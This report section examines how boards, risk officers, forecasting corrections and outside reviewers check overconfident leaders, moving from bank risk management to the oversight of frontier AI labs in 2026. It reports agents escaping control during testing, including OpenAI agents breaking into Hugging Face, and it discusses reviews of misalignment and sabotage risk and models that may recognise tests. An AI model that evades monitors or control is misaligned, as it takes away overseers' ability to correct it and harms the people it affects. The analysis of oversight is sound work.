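Lawsuits may have a similar effect. Banerjee, Humphery-Jenner and colleagues found in *Executive overconfidence and securities class actions* that companies with overconfident executives were more likely to face shareholder lawsuits, and that overconfident chief executives seemed to moderate their behaviour after one. When an AI agent pays a fake supplier, the company bears the loss, so the executive who approved the agent may learn less from it.

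### Risk officers with standing

Banks employ risk officers partly because traders and executives can earn large bonuses from risks that go wrong only years later. Ellul and Yerramilli (2012), in *Stronger Risk Controls, Lower Risk*, measured the standing of these officers at 72 large US banking groups between 1994 and 2009. Their index combines six facts:

- whether the bank has a chief risk officer
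- whether that person is an executive officer
- whether she is one of the five best-paid executives
- how her pay compares with the chief executive's
- whether an independent director on the risk committee has worked in finance
- whether the committee meets more often than average

The main outcome is tail risk, the average fall in a bank's share price on its worst 5% of trading days in a year. The typical figure was 4.7%. When a bank's index was one standard deviation higher, its tail risk the next year was between 5.4% and 13.2% lower, depending on the method. This is a modest difference, which would reduce a 4.7% fall to between 4.4% and 4.1%. Banks with a higher index before the financial crisis also had fewer bad loans and better returns in 2007 and 2008.

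Having a risk officer in name did not guarantee safety. In 1994, 40% of the banks had a chief risk officer, and by 2008 they all did. But the officer was among the five best-paid executives in only about a fifth of bank-years, and in 69% of bank-years no independent director on the risk committee had worked in finance. Uber's self-driving division had a safety manager, but he was also its head of operations.

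Cautious banks may both take fewer risks and give their risk officers more power, so the officers might not be the cause of the lower risk. Ellul and Yerramilli found some support for this. Banks that lost heavily in the 1998 Russian crisis had weaker risk management over the following decade and did not strengthen it more than other banks did. Comparing each bank with itself over time removes permanent differences in culture, and further tests suggested that changing attitudes to risk could not explain the whole result. But they say the effects of risk officers and of a bank's attitude to risk are very hard to separate.

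Boards can also set limits on risk in advance. *Risk governance* found that US banking groups performed better if their boards had adopted formal practices for deciding how much risk to accept. This may be because better-run banks are more likely to adopt such practices.

### Correcting the forecast instead of the person

Boards and risk officers have to argue with a confident leader. Reference class forecasting avoids much of the argument by basing the forecast on the results of similar past projects. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky proposed the idea in the 1970s, and the planning researcher Bent Flyvbjerg turned it into a procedure for large construction projects. A planner collects data on comparable projects, calculates how far each exceeded its budget, and raises the new budget until the risk of exceeding it is acceptable.

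In 2004, Flyvbjerg and the consultancy COWI used data on 46 rail projects to estimate, for the UK's Department for Transport, how much planners should add to their budgets. They estimated that a planner should add 40% to have an even chance of staying within the budget, and 57% to reduce the chance of an overrun to 20%.

The method was used early on for a tram line in Edinburgh. Its promoters estimated a base cost of £255 million and added about 25% for surprises, for a total of roughly £320 million. Data from other rail projects suggested £357 million for an even chance of staying within budget, and £400 million for a better chance. The city opened a single line in 2014, largely along the same route, for about £776 million. Inflation and a long contract dispute explain part of the difference, but even the corrected estimate was far too low.

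The UK Treasury applies a similar adjustment for optimism to public projects more generally. In guidance based on a review of 50 large projects, it suggests adding up to 24% to the capital cost of a standard building and up to 200% for equipment and software development. Project teams can reduce the adjustment by showing that they have dealt with particular risks.

Flyvbjerg argues that planners often underestimate costs deliberately to win approval, and adding 57% to their estimates corrects for that as well as for honest optimism. But planners who expect the adjustment can submit a lower estimate. The percentages also describe past overruns, which does not prove that later budgets became accurate.

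The method needs enough similar projects to include the rare disasters. In 2011 Flyvbjerg and Alexander Budzier reported that 1,471 IT projects had exceeded their budgets by 27% on average, but that one in six had gone over by about 200%. A company with records of only five projects could easily have no overrun of that size among them.

For an AI agent, the useful comparison is between the error rate in the pilot and the error rate in full use. Suppose ten similar companies shared both figures, and the second was 1.1, 1.2, 1.3, 1.5, 1.6, 1.8, 2, 2.5, 3 and 6 times the first. A finance chief whose pilot had a 1% error rate should then expect about 1.7% in full use, and should plan for 2.5% if she accepts a 20% chance of being wrong. In the earlier example, checking every invoice saves money when the error rate is above 1.25%, so the other companies' experience would change her decision even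 if she fully trusted her own data. Companies would first have to create such a shared record, and they have little reason to publish their error rates.

### Independent validation of bank models

Banks rely on statistical models to set credit limits and estimate losses. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, which supervises national banks, issued guidance on checking these models. The guidance called for "effective challenge", meaning criticism from people who understand the model, have no stake in its approval and have enough influence to get it changed.

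JPMorgan's losses of more than $6 billion in 2012 show what can happen when that influence is missing. The bank's investment office wanted a new model of how much its trades could lose in a day, and model reviewers approved it. For the first quarter, the estimate was $67 million under the new model and $129 million under the old one. JPMorgan later found that a spreadsheet behind the new model divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made the trades look less risky. The bank had a validation process, but the people who wanted the lower number were pressing for the model's approval.

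There is no estimate of the effect of model validation comparable to those for boards, probably because all large US banks came under the guidance at about the same time, leaving few other banks to compare them with.

The agencies replaced that guidance on April 17, 2026, according to OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026). The new version still covers validation and monitoring, but supervisors will not criticize banks for departing from it, and the agencies expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. The guidance excludes generative and agentic AI because they are new and changing quickly. It therefore covers a traditional credit-scoring model but not a payment agent built on a language model.

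In November the OCC published a separate framework for examiners, *Super Intelligence* (2026), which uses the US administration's new term for AI. It suggests more independent validation and more direct human oversight where failure would do more harm. The OCC notes, for example, that a simple rules-based agent that can start transactions could be riskier than a sophisticated model that only helps draft internal documents. But Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) points out that the framework sets no supervisory expectations for banks.

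### Costs and limits of restraint

A board that stops bad projects may also stop good ones, and companies led by overconfident chief executives produce more patents than others. The Sarbanes-Oxley results are partly reassuring, because research spending added less to a company's value under more confident chief executives before the reforms, but not afterwards. But those results cover listed companies that survived long enough to appear in the data, and they don't measure the value of projects that nobody started.

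A powerful board's effect on innovation may depend on what its directors know. According to the Strategic Management Society's *Overconfident CEOs are more apt to pursue breakthrough innovations*, researchers concluded that powerful boards help overconfident chief executives succeed but can do harm if the directors lack expertise. A board that can stop an AI rollout but can't interpret an error report might cancel a good agent after one embarrassing mistake and leave a dangerous one running.

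Boards also choose the leaders they are supposed to restrain, and promotion contests can favour overconfident candidates. In Goel and Thakor's *Overconfidence, CEO selection, and corporate governance* (2008), this happens even when the board acts purely for shareholders, although the board later fires chief executives who prove extremely overconfident or extremely timid. An AI rollout can happen quickly, so firing the leader afterwards may be too late.

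Directors also learn about a project mainly from the executives who run it. If a finance chief reports that her agent handles 99% of invoices correctly, the board may never hear that the figure comes from easy invoices, or that nobody has checked the payments that went through. GUBERNA, the Belgian institute of directors, warns that overconfident chief executives are most aggressive when their company is doing well, which is when boards tend to relax.

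Formal approval can also make each person less careful. In a 2023 experiment at the Technical University of Berlin, 42 people searched images of circuit boards for defects, and half of them believed they were working with a robot that had already checked the boards. Of the five defects the robot missed, the people working with it found 3.3 on average, while those working alone found 4.2. Both groups spent about the same time searching, so a record of hours would not have shown the difference.

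Adding a second check helps only if it doesn't weaken the first one too much. If one reviewer catches 80% of errors, two such reviewers working independently would together miss only 4%. But if each relies on the other and catches only half, together they miss 25%, more than the 20% that one careful reviewer would miss.

### Boards that understand AI

Research on boards' knowledge of AI has focused on profits. In 2025 MIT's Center for Information Systems Research reported that companies whose boards understood digital technology and AI had a return on equity 10.9 percentage points higher than their peers. Successful companies may find it easier to recruit such directors, so the gap could exist even if the directors contributed nothing. The gap also isn't evidence of better safeguards, since a company could raise its return on equity by cutting reviewers.

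As of December 2026, no published study appears to compare AI incidents at companies with and without an AI committee. Such a study would need to count near misses as well as public failures. Otherwise, companies with good committees could appear to have the worst records, because a committee that looks harder will find more problems.

### Who could decide what about an invoice agent

The evidence on boards, banks and forecasts suggests a way to divide the finance chief's decisions among several people. Nobody has tested this arrangement on AI agents, so all of it is inference.

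| Decision | Who could make it | Closest evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Highest acceptable error rate | The board's risk committee, before the pilot | Limits on risk at banks |
| Expected error rate in full use | An analyst outside the project, using similar deployments | Reference class forecasting |
| Whether the agent is ready | Someone who neither built nor chose it | Model validation, where effects are unmeasured |
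| Whether to stop the rollout | A senior risk officer whose bonus doesn't depend on the savings | Ellul and Yerramilli's index |
| Whether there are enough reviewers | Internal auditors who report to the audit committee | The Sarbanes-Oxley reforms |

The order of these decisions matters as much as who makes them. If the finance chief sees the pilot's results before anyone sets the error limit, she can argue that whatever rate the agent achieved is acceptable. Suppose the committee sets the limit at 1.25%, auditors check 400 randomly chosen payments a month, and they agree to stop the rollout whenever they find ten or more errors. An agent exactly at the limit would trigger a needless stop in about 3% of months. An agent with a 3% error rate would have about a 76% chance of being stopped in the first month and about a 94% chance within two months.

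The auditors should track reviewers' time as well as their number. In the earlier example, review time per difficult invoice fell by two thirds, but a headcount report would have shown no change. The auditors could also run the planted-error tests without telling the finance chief which invoices are fake.

Few manufacturers with 10,000 invoices a month have a chief risk officer, and the finance chief may be the most senior person who understands the payment system. The owner could still give an outside accountant the monthly sample and the authority to pause payments. The accountant should report to the owner, because a finance chief who controlled the appointment could replace an accountant who criticized her.

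## Rules and outside review that can check AI deployment in 2026

The people who are supposed to check frontier AI companies include directors, trustees, outside evaluators and government officials. They differ in whether they can stop a deployment, how much they see, and whether they have ever stepped in.

### OpenAI's board and its safety committee

On November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired its chief executive, Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid" with it. The board had the legal power to do this. Within days, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, OpenAI's largest investor. Many employees had money at stake, because OpenAI was about to let them sell shares at a price that valued the company at about $86 billion. Altman had his job back in less than a week, and three of the four directors who had voted him out lost their seats.

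Altman's firing is weaker evidence about safety than people often assume. The law firm WilmerHale reviewed the firing for OpenAI and concluded in 2024 that the directors had lost trust in Altman and had not acted over product safety or the pace of development. But Helen Toner, one of the directors who left, later said the board had learned of ChatGPT's release from Twitter. If so, the directors had no chance to question the release beforehand.

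OpenAI has a Safety and Security Committee of directors from the nonprofit foundation that controls the company. In October 2025 the attorneys general of Delaware and California allowed OpenAI to restructure its business on certain conditions. Under those conditions, the committee can require safety measures, up to halting a model's release, and directors must consider only OpenAI's mission, not shareholders' profits, when they decide on safety.

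The committee's record is unknown. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, declined to tell the Associated Press in November 2025 whether it had ever stopped a release. Like other boards, it depends on executives' briefings. Because it mainly reviews releases, it could easily miss incidents during internal testing, such as when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face.

### Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

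Anthropic's main internal check is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees own no shares in the company and elect some of its directors. Anthropic set it up so that people without a financial interest would eventually choose most of the board.

Anthropic's founders can still outvote the trustees under the arrangement set out in the company's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on October 26 for a planned stock market listing. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026), a close reading by a writer who follows the industry, concludes that the founders will largely run the company through a special share, and that together with the employees they can overrule the Trust. The Trust takes over only once enough founders have left. Anthropic's founders and employees could apparently reverse a board decision under the company's rules, whereas OpenAI's employees had to threaten to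 resign to reverse their board's decision.

The Trust may also ask for an outside review of Anthropic's risk reports, in which the company estimates how much harm its models could do. The Trust had not done so when the August 2026 report came out, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report*. That report included a serious lapse, though it counts in Anthropic's favour that it disclosed this itself. For about eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026, filters meant to stop a model from helping anyone build a biological weapon did not run on contractors' conversations, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*.

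### Promises that depend on what rivals do

Several companies have published safety policies that let them do less if competitors do less. OpenAI's 2025 policy allows it to adjust its requirements after a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. If it does so, it must announce the change publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully raise the overall risk of severe harm. Google wrote in 2025 that its adoption of its own safety protocols might depend on whether others in the field adopted similar ones.

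In February 2026, the third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy dropped the company's promise to stop training more powerful models if it could not show that its safeguards were adequate. Time reported that the new policy commits Anthropic to delay development if its leaders think both that it is leading the race and that the risk of catastrophe is significant. Leaders who underestimate the risk may not think the second condition is met. Anthropic has amended the policy since, but the changes listed in its *Risk Report* (2026) concern other matters, such as the thresholds for automated research and for biological weapons.

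*Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes an exchange about these changes. Nathan Calvin, an AI policy advocate, cited the lost promise as one of several signs that Anthropic was putting growth ahead of safety. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied that the policy needed flexibility and that the company had made sacrifices for safety, such as delaying a model and supporting California's AI law. Both can be right, since a company may make such sacrifices and still remain free to stop making them.

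Whether OpenAI's promise to remain more protective than its rivals prevents a race to the bottom depends on how well each company judges the others' safeguards. Suppose two companies both have safeguards at level 10, and each aims to stay one level above its rival but underrates the rival's safeguards by two levels. The first company thinks its rival is at 8 and drops to 9. The second then thinks the first is at 7 and drops to 8. Both keep lowering their safeguards because each wrongly believes it is the safer company, an error called overplacement. Outside reviewers who could compare both companies' safeguards would correct it.

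### METR's challenge to Anthropic's risk estimate

Anthropic writes down how dangerous it thinks its AI is, which most executives never do. Its August report rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models "low" as of July 15, up from "very low" in February.

In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, METR's Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed in October that the risk was probably low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause a catastrophe. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and training. They called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that their own methods would have detected a higher risk.

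The reasons matter because they determine how the risk changes with the next model. For illustration, suppose a catastrophe requires a model that is capable of causing one, misaligned enough to try, and able to get past the safeguards:

| | Capable | Misaligned | Gets past safeguards | Risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Company, current model | 1% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 10,000 |
| Reviewer, current model | 1% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 400 |
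| Company, next model | 50% | 10% | 10% | 1 in 200 |
| Reviewer, next model | 50% | 50% | 50% | 1 in 8 |

The reviewer might agree with the company that the current risk is low. If the company's leaders took this agreement as support for their whole argument, they would release the next model with far too much confidence.

Anthropic's argument also shows how overprecision can enter a careful document. The claim that its models are "very unlikely" to have severe hidden misalignment of the most pervasive kind rests on four others, two of which reach only "unlikely" and two only "somewhat unlikely". Weak pieces of evidence can support a strong conclusion if they are independent. Four independent pieces that each cut the odds by two-thirds would together reduce an even chance to about 1%. If all four depended on the same assumption, for example that models behave in tests as they do in real use,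 the chance could still be 25%. Anthropic's report lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than Anthropic believes.

Jurkovic and colleagues worked only from Anthropic's internal version of the report. Examples that Anthropic withheld from the public version led them to think its monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Anthropic had the right to veto or redact the review but did neither. The review appeared about 14 weeks after the date the risk estimate described, so it could not have delayed the models it covered.

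METR had found similar weaknesses before. In March, METR (2026) questioned the strength of Anthropic's reasoning about the risk of sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6. In May, METR (2026) agreed that Opus 4.6 was very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research, but it relied on other evidence, including its own tests. It said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone, which included a small staff survey in which Anthropic had counted a missing answer as a "no".

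A fourth review, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), looked at the same kind of risk in newer models and again agreed that catastrophic risk was low. But it found it plausible that the July models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold for automated research. If so, the models' limited capability may not keep the risk low for much longer.

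### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside reviewers have gained much better access since the spring. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) described a four-week pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI on the risk of agents operating inside those companies without permission. In October, Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced that a METR team would get access similar to an employee's. *Six évaluateurs indépendants s’installent chez Anthropic* (Boero, 2026) reports that the team has six people and that Anthropic can't veto their conclusions.

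Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that external evaluators need to work inside AI companies. Testers used to see a model only shortly before its release, but some of the worst risks arise earlier, while the company is using it internally. Many risks also depend on company procedures, such as whether monitors cover every use of the model, and nobody can learn this from testing the model alone. Apollo had an interest in the argument because it wanted to become such an evaluator, but the Hugging Face break-in supports the argument.

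Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, reports that on November 16 OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including Apollo and METR. He welcomes the agreements but argues that they fall short of Altman's September pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Giving outside evaluators access does not guarantee that the public learns much. In METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), the evaluators could state their main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence they had found most informative. Anthropic said it did so to avoid giving other developers information that could speed up their work. Readers therefore have to trust METR's judgment, as they previously had to trust Anthropic's, although METR doesn't profit from the models.

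Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff, its people are socially close to those they evaluate, and Anthropic can withdraw whatever authority it grants. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to AI company employees and that it shares an office building with some of them. The objection about authority is harder to answer, because METR can publish a warning but can't stop a release.

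Publishing can still have an effect. For example, OpenAI extended its monitoring after outside testers found gaps in it. A leader who thought the monitoring was already good enough would have had no reason to look for those gaps.

### The White House Accord

On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reported that the vice president presented the accord as an alternative to regulation. An administration task force adopted its charter in October, according to *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026).

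The Accord had no deadlines until December 3. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, lists the dates that the companies have now accepted:

- By December 31, 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an outside auditor, and announce a timeline for technical safety controls.
- By January 31, 2027, it will have minimum internal standards for those controls and "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee that reviews compliance.

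The Accord is nonbinding, according to a Semafor passage quoted in Political Wire's *Trump AI Task Force Sets First Safety Control Deadlines* (2026). Stan points out that the auditors have no deadline. A company could therefore hire an auditor in December, release several models in the spring and receive the audit in the summer. The auditors would also need the right to see internal testing, which the published commitments do not mention.

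As of early December, none of the deadlines had passed. Amazon, whose engineers let an AI agent change live systems, is not among the signatories.

### Testing before release in the United States

The US government has tested some models before release since 2024. In May 2026 it signed new agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, according to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026). An executive order in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to top models up to 30 days before release, and disclaimed any licensing requirement.

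On June 12, the Commerce Department used a much stronger power, export controls, to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. It allowed them back on July 1. OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (October 2026) calls the result a licensing system in practice.

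This is the clearest case of an outside body stopping a frontier deployment, and Anthropic's confidence in its models did not change the outcome. But officials can be overconfident too. In November the administration was still refusing to release information about the testing framework, so outsiders cannot check whether its officials are better than the companies at telling dangerous models from safe ones.

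### The EU AI Act

The European Commission has had enforcement powers over general-purpose AI models since August 2, 2026. It can demand information, evaluate a model and restrict its sale in the EU. It can also fine a provider up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover of €50 billion, the limit is €1.5 billion.

The Commission had not publicly used its strongest powers by early December, but Bloomberg reported on December 4 that it planned to open formal investigations of Anthropic and OpenAI as soon as that month. Some lawyers argue that the Act's research exemption covers the tests that led to both companies' incidents. If they are right, the EU can act on a model that a company sells but not on the company's tests of that model.

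The Act's human oversight duties cover "high-risk" uses, such as screening job applicants or deciding who gets a loan. Companies that build such systems must design them so that people can understand, override and stop them. Companies that use them must assign people with the competence, training and authority to do so. The Act also mentions automation bias. These duties were due to apply from August 2026, but EU lawmakers agreed to postpone them to December 2, 2027, and to August 2, 2028 for AI built into regulated products such as machinery.

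The duties do not specify how many reviewers a company needs or how long they must spend on each case. A leader who overrates an AI system could appoint one trained person with full authority and allow three minutes per decision. A regulator would then have to argue that this is not effective oversight. The delay also gives companies more than a year to get used to light review before the duties apply.

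### California's suit against OpenAI

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on November 16, 2026, over the break-in at Hugging Face. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that Bonta accuses the company of knowingly developing advanced models without the necessary safeguards and of misleading the public about safety. He wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from them. OpenAI replied that the suit singles it out for a problem every major AI lab has found, and pointed to the reports and safeguards it has published since July.

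The complaint alleges that OpenAI told investigators of more than 80 incidents in which it lost control of agents during testing but publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026). If a court confirms those numbers, they would be better evidence of OpenAI's beliefs than most public statements, because a company that has counted 80 such incidents can't easily claim that another was unthinkable. Huo (2026), in *California sues OpenAI over hacking risks*, quotes the attorney general's office calling the attack "entirely foreseeable". The office made that judgment after the attack, so the warnings from May and June deserve more weight.

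The suit seeks $2,500 for each violation by each of two defendants. If a court counted 80 violations, the total would be $400,000, a very small sum for OpenAI. A court order could matter far more because it could set enforceable rules for how OpenAI tests its models. Discovery, in which each side must hand over documents, could also show what OpenAI's leaders expected when they let the tests resume in July.

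California's frontier AI law, in force since January 2026, lets the attorney general seek up to $1 million from a large developer that breaks its own published safety framework. That gives companies a reason to promise less. Calvin complains that Anthropic wrote a weaker "frontier compliance framework" alongside its main policy, with no binding provisions on models it uses internally.

### The case against heavier checks

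Delay is the most obvious drawback of outside review. A 30-day wait for a model that would earn $10 million a day postpones $300 million of revenue. If the wait might reveal a flaw that could cost $30 billion, it is worthwhile if it lowers the chance of that loss by at least one percentage point. The same wait is probably not worthwhile for a routine update. A regulator that loses nothing from delay may require too much of it, and a developer that bears only part of the harm from a flaw may accept too little. Delays can also hurt people who would have used the model to find security flaws or do medical research.

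Outside checks can also expose sensitive information. Anthropic argues that some safety information would help attackers or competitors, and each additional evaluator is another person a spy could target. These risks support letting a few trusted reviewers see everything and publish their conclusions, which is roughly Anthropic's arrangement with METR. They are a weaker reason to withhold the number of incidents from the public.

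Companies that agree to slow down together risk breaking antitrust law. The Associated Press reported in September that chatbot subscribers had sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, claiming that the companies' leaders had made an illegal agreement by publicly supporting slower development. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman said that safety work need not wait for one. A government rule that applies to every company avoids most of this problem, because the companies do not have to agree on anything. Anthropic's policy is to slow down only if the whole industry does, which makes such a rule more important.

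Auditors may go easy on clients who choose and pay them. In an experiment in Gujarat, India, published by Esther Duflo and colleagues in 2013, auditors who were assigned to factories at random, paid from a central fund and spot-checked were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met a pollution limit. The Accord lets each company hire its own auditor. METR says it takes no payment from AI companies for its evaluations. Accenture, which Anthropic has also chosen as an evaluator, has a business group that helps clients adopt Claude. That doesn't mean Accenture will be lenient, but the Accord could remove the doubt at little cost if companies paid into a common fund and someone else assigned the auditors.

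### What an overconfident leader could ignore

An overconfident leader sincerely believes that a check is unnecessary, so the useful comparison is what happens when he refuses to comply.

| Check | Power over a deployment | Known use by early December 2026 | What the leader could do |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's safety committee | Can halt a release | None made public | Brief it too optimistically |
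| Anthropic's Trust | Elects directors | No public case of stopping a model | Overrule it with the founders and employees |
| Outside evaluators | Can publish warnings | Led OpenAI to monitor more of its training | Dispute the findings and release anyway |
| White House Accord | None | Deadlines still to come | Miss a deadline and face criticism |
| US export controls | Can force a withdrawal | Two Anthropic models for 19 days | Comply, or go to court |
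| EU AI Act | Can restrict sales and impose fines | Investigations reportedly planned | Argue that testing is exempt |
| California's suit | A judge could order changes | Pending | Fight it for years |

Binding rules are harder to ignore, but not all of them correct for a leader's mistaken beliefs about risk. A rule that tells a company to stop when the company judges the risk to be high leaves the decision to the person whose judgment is in doubt, even if a court can enforce the rule. The California law works partly like this, because it holds companies to frameworks they write themselves. A rule with a fixed trigger, such as pausing all tests after any confirmed escape until an outsider has checked the repairs, would bind confident and worried leaders equally, but it would also stop some safe tests.

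Voluntary checks can still work on a leader who misjudges the risk of deploying a system but is willing to listen, though not on one who knowingly takes that risk to keep up with a rival.

Few of these checks apply to the manufacturer's finance chief. The EU does not list paying invoices as a high-risk use, the Accord covers only its signatories, and METR evaluates the companies that build models. Her bank probably has more power over her agent than any of them, because it can refuse to send large payments without a second person's approval.
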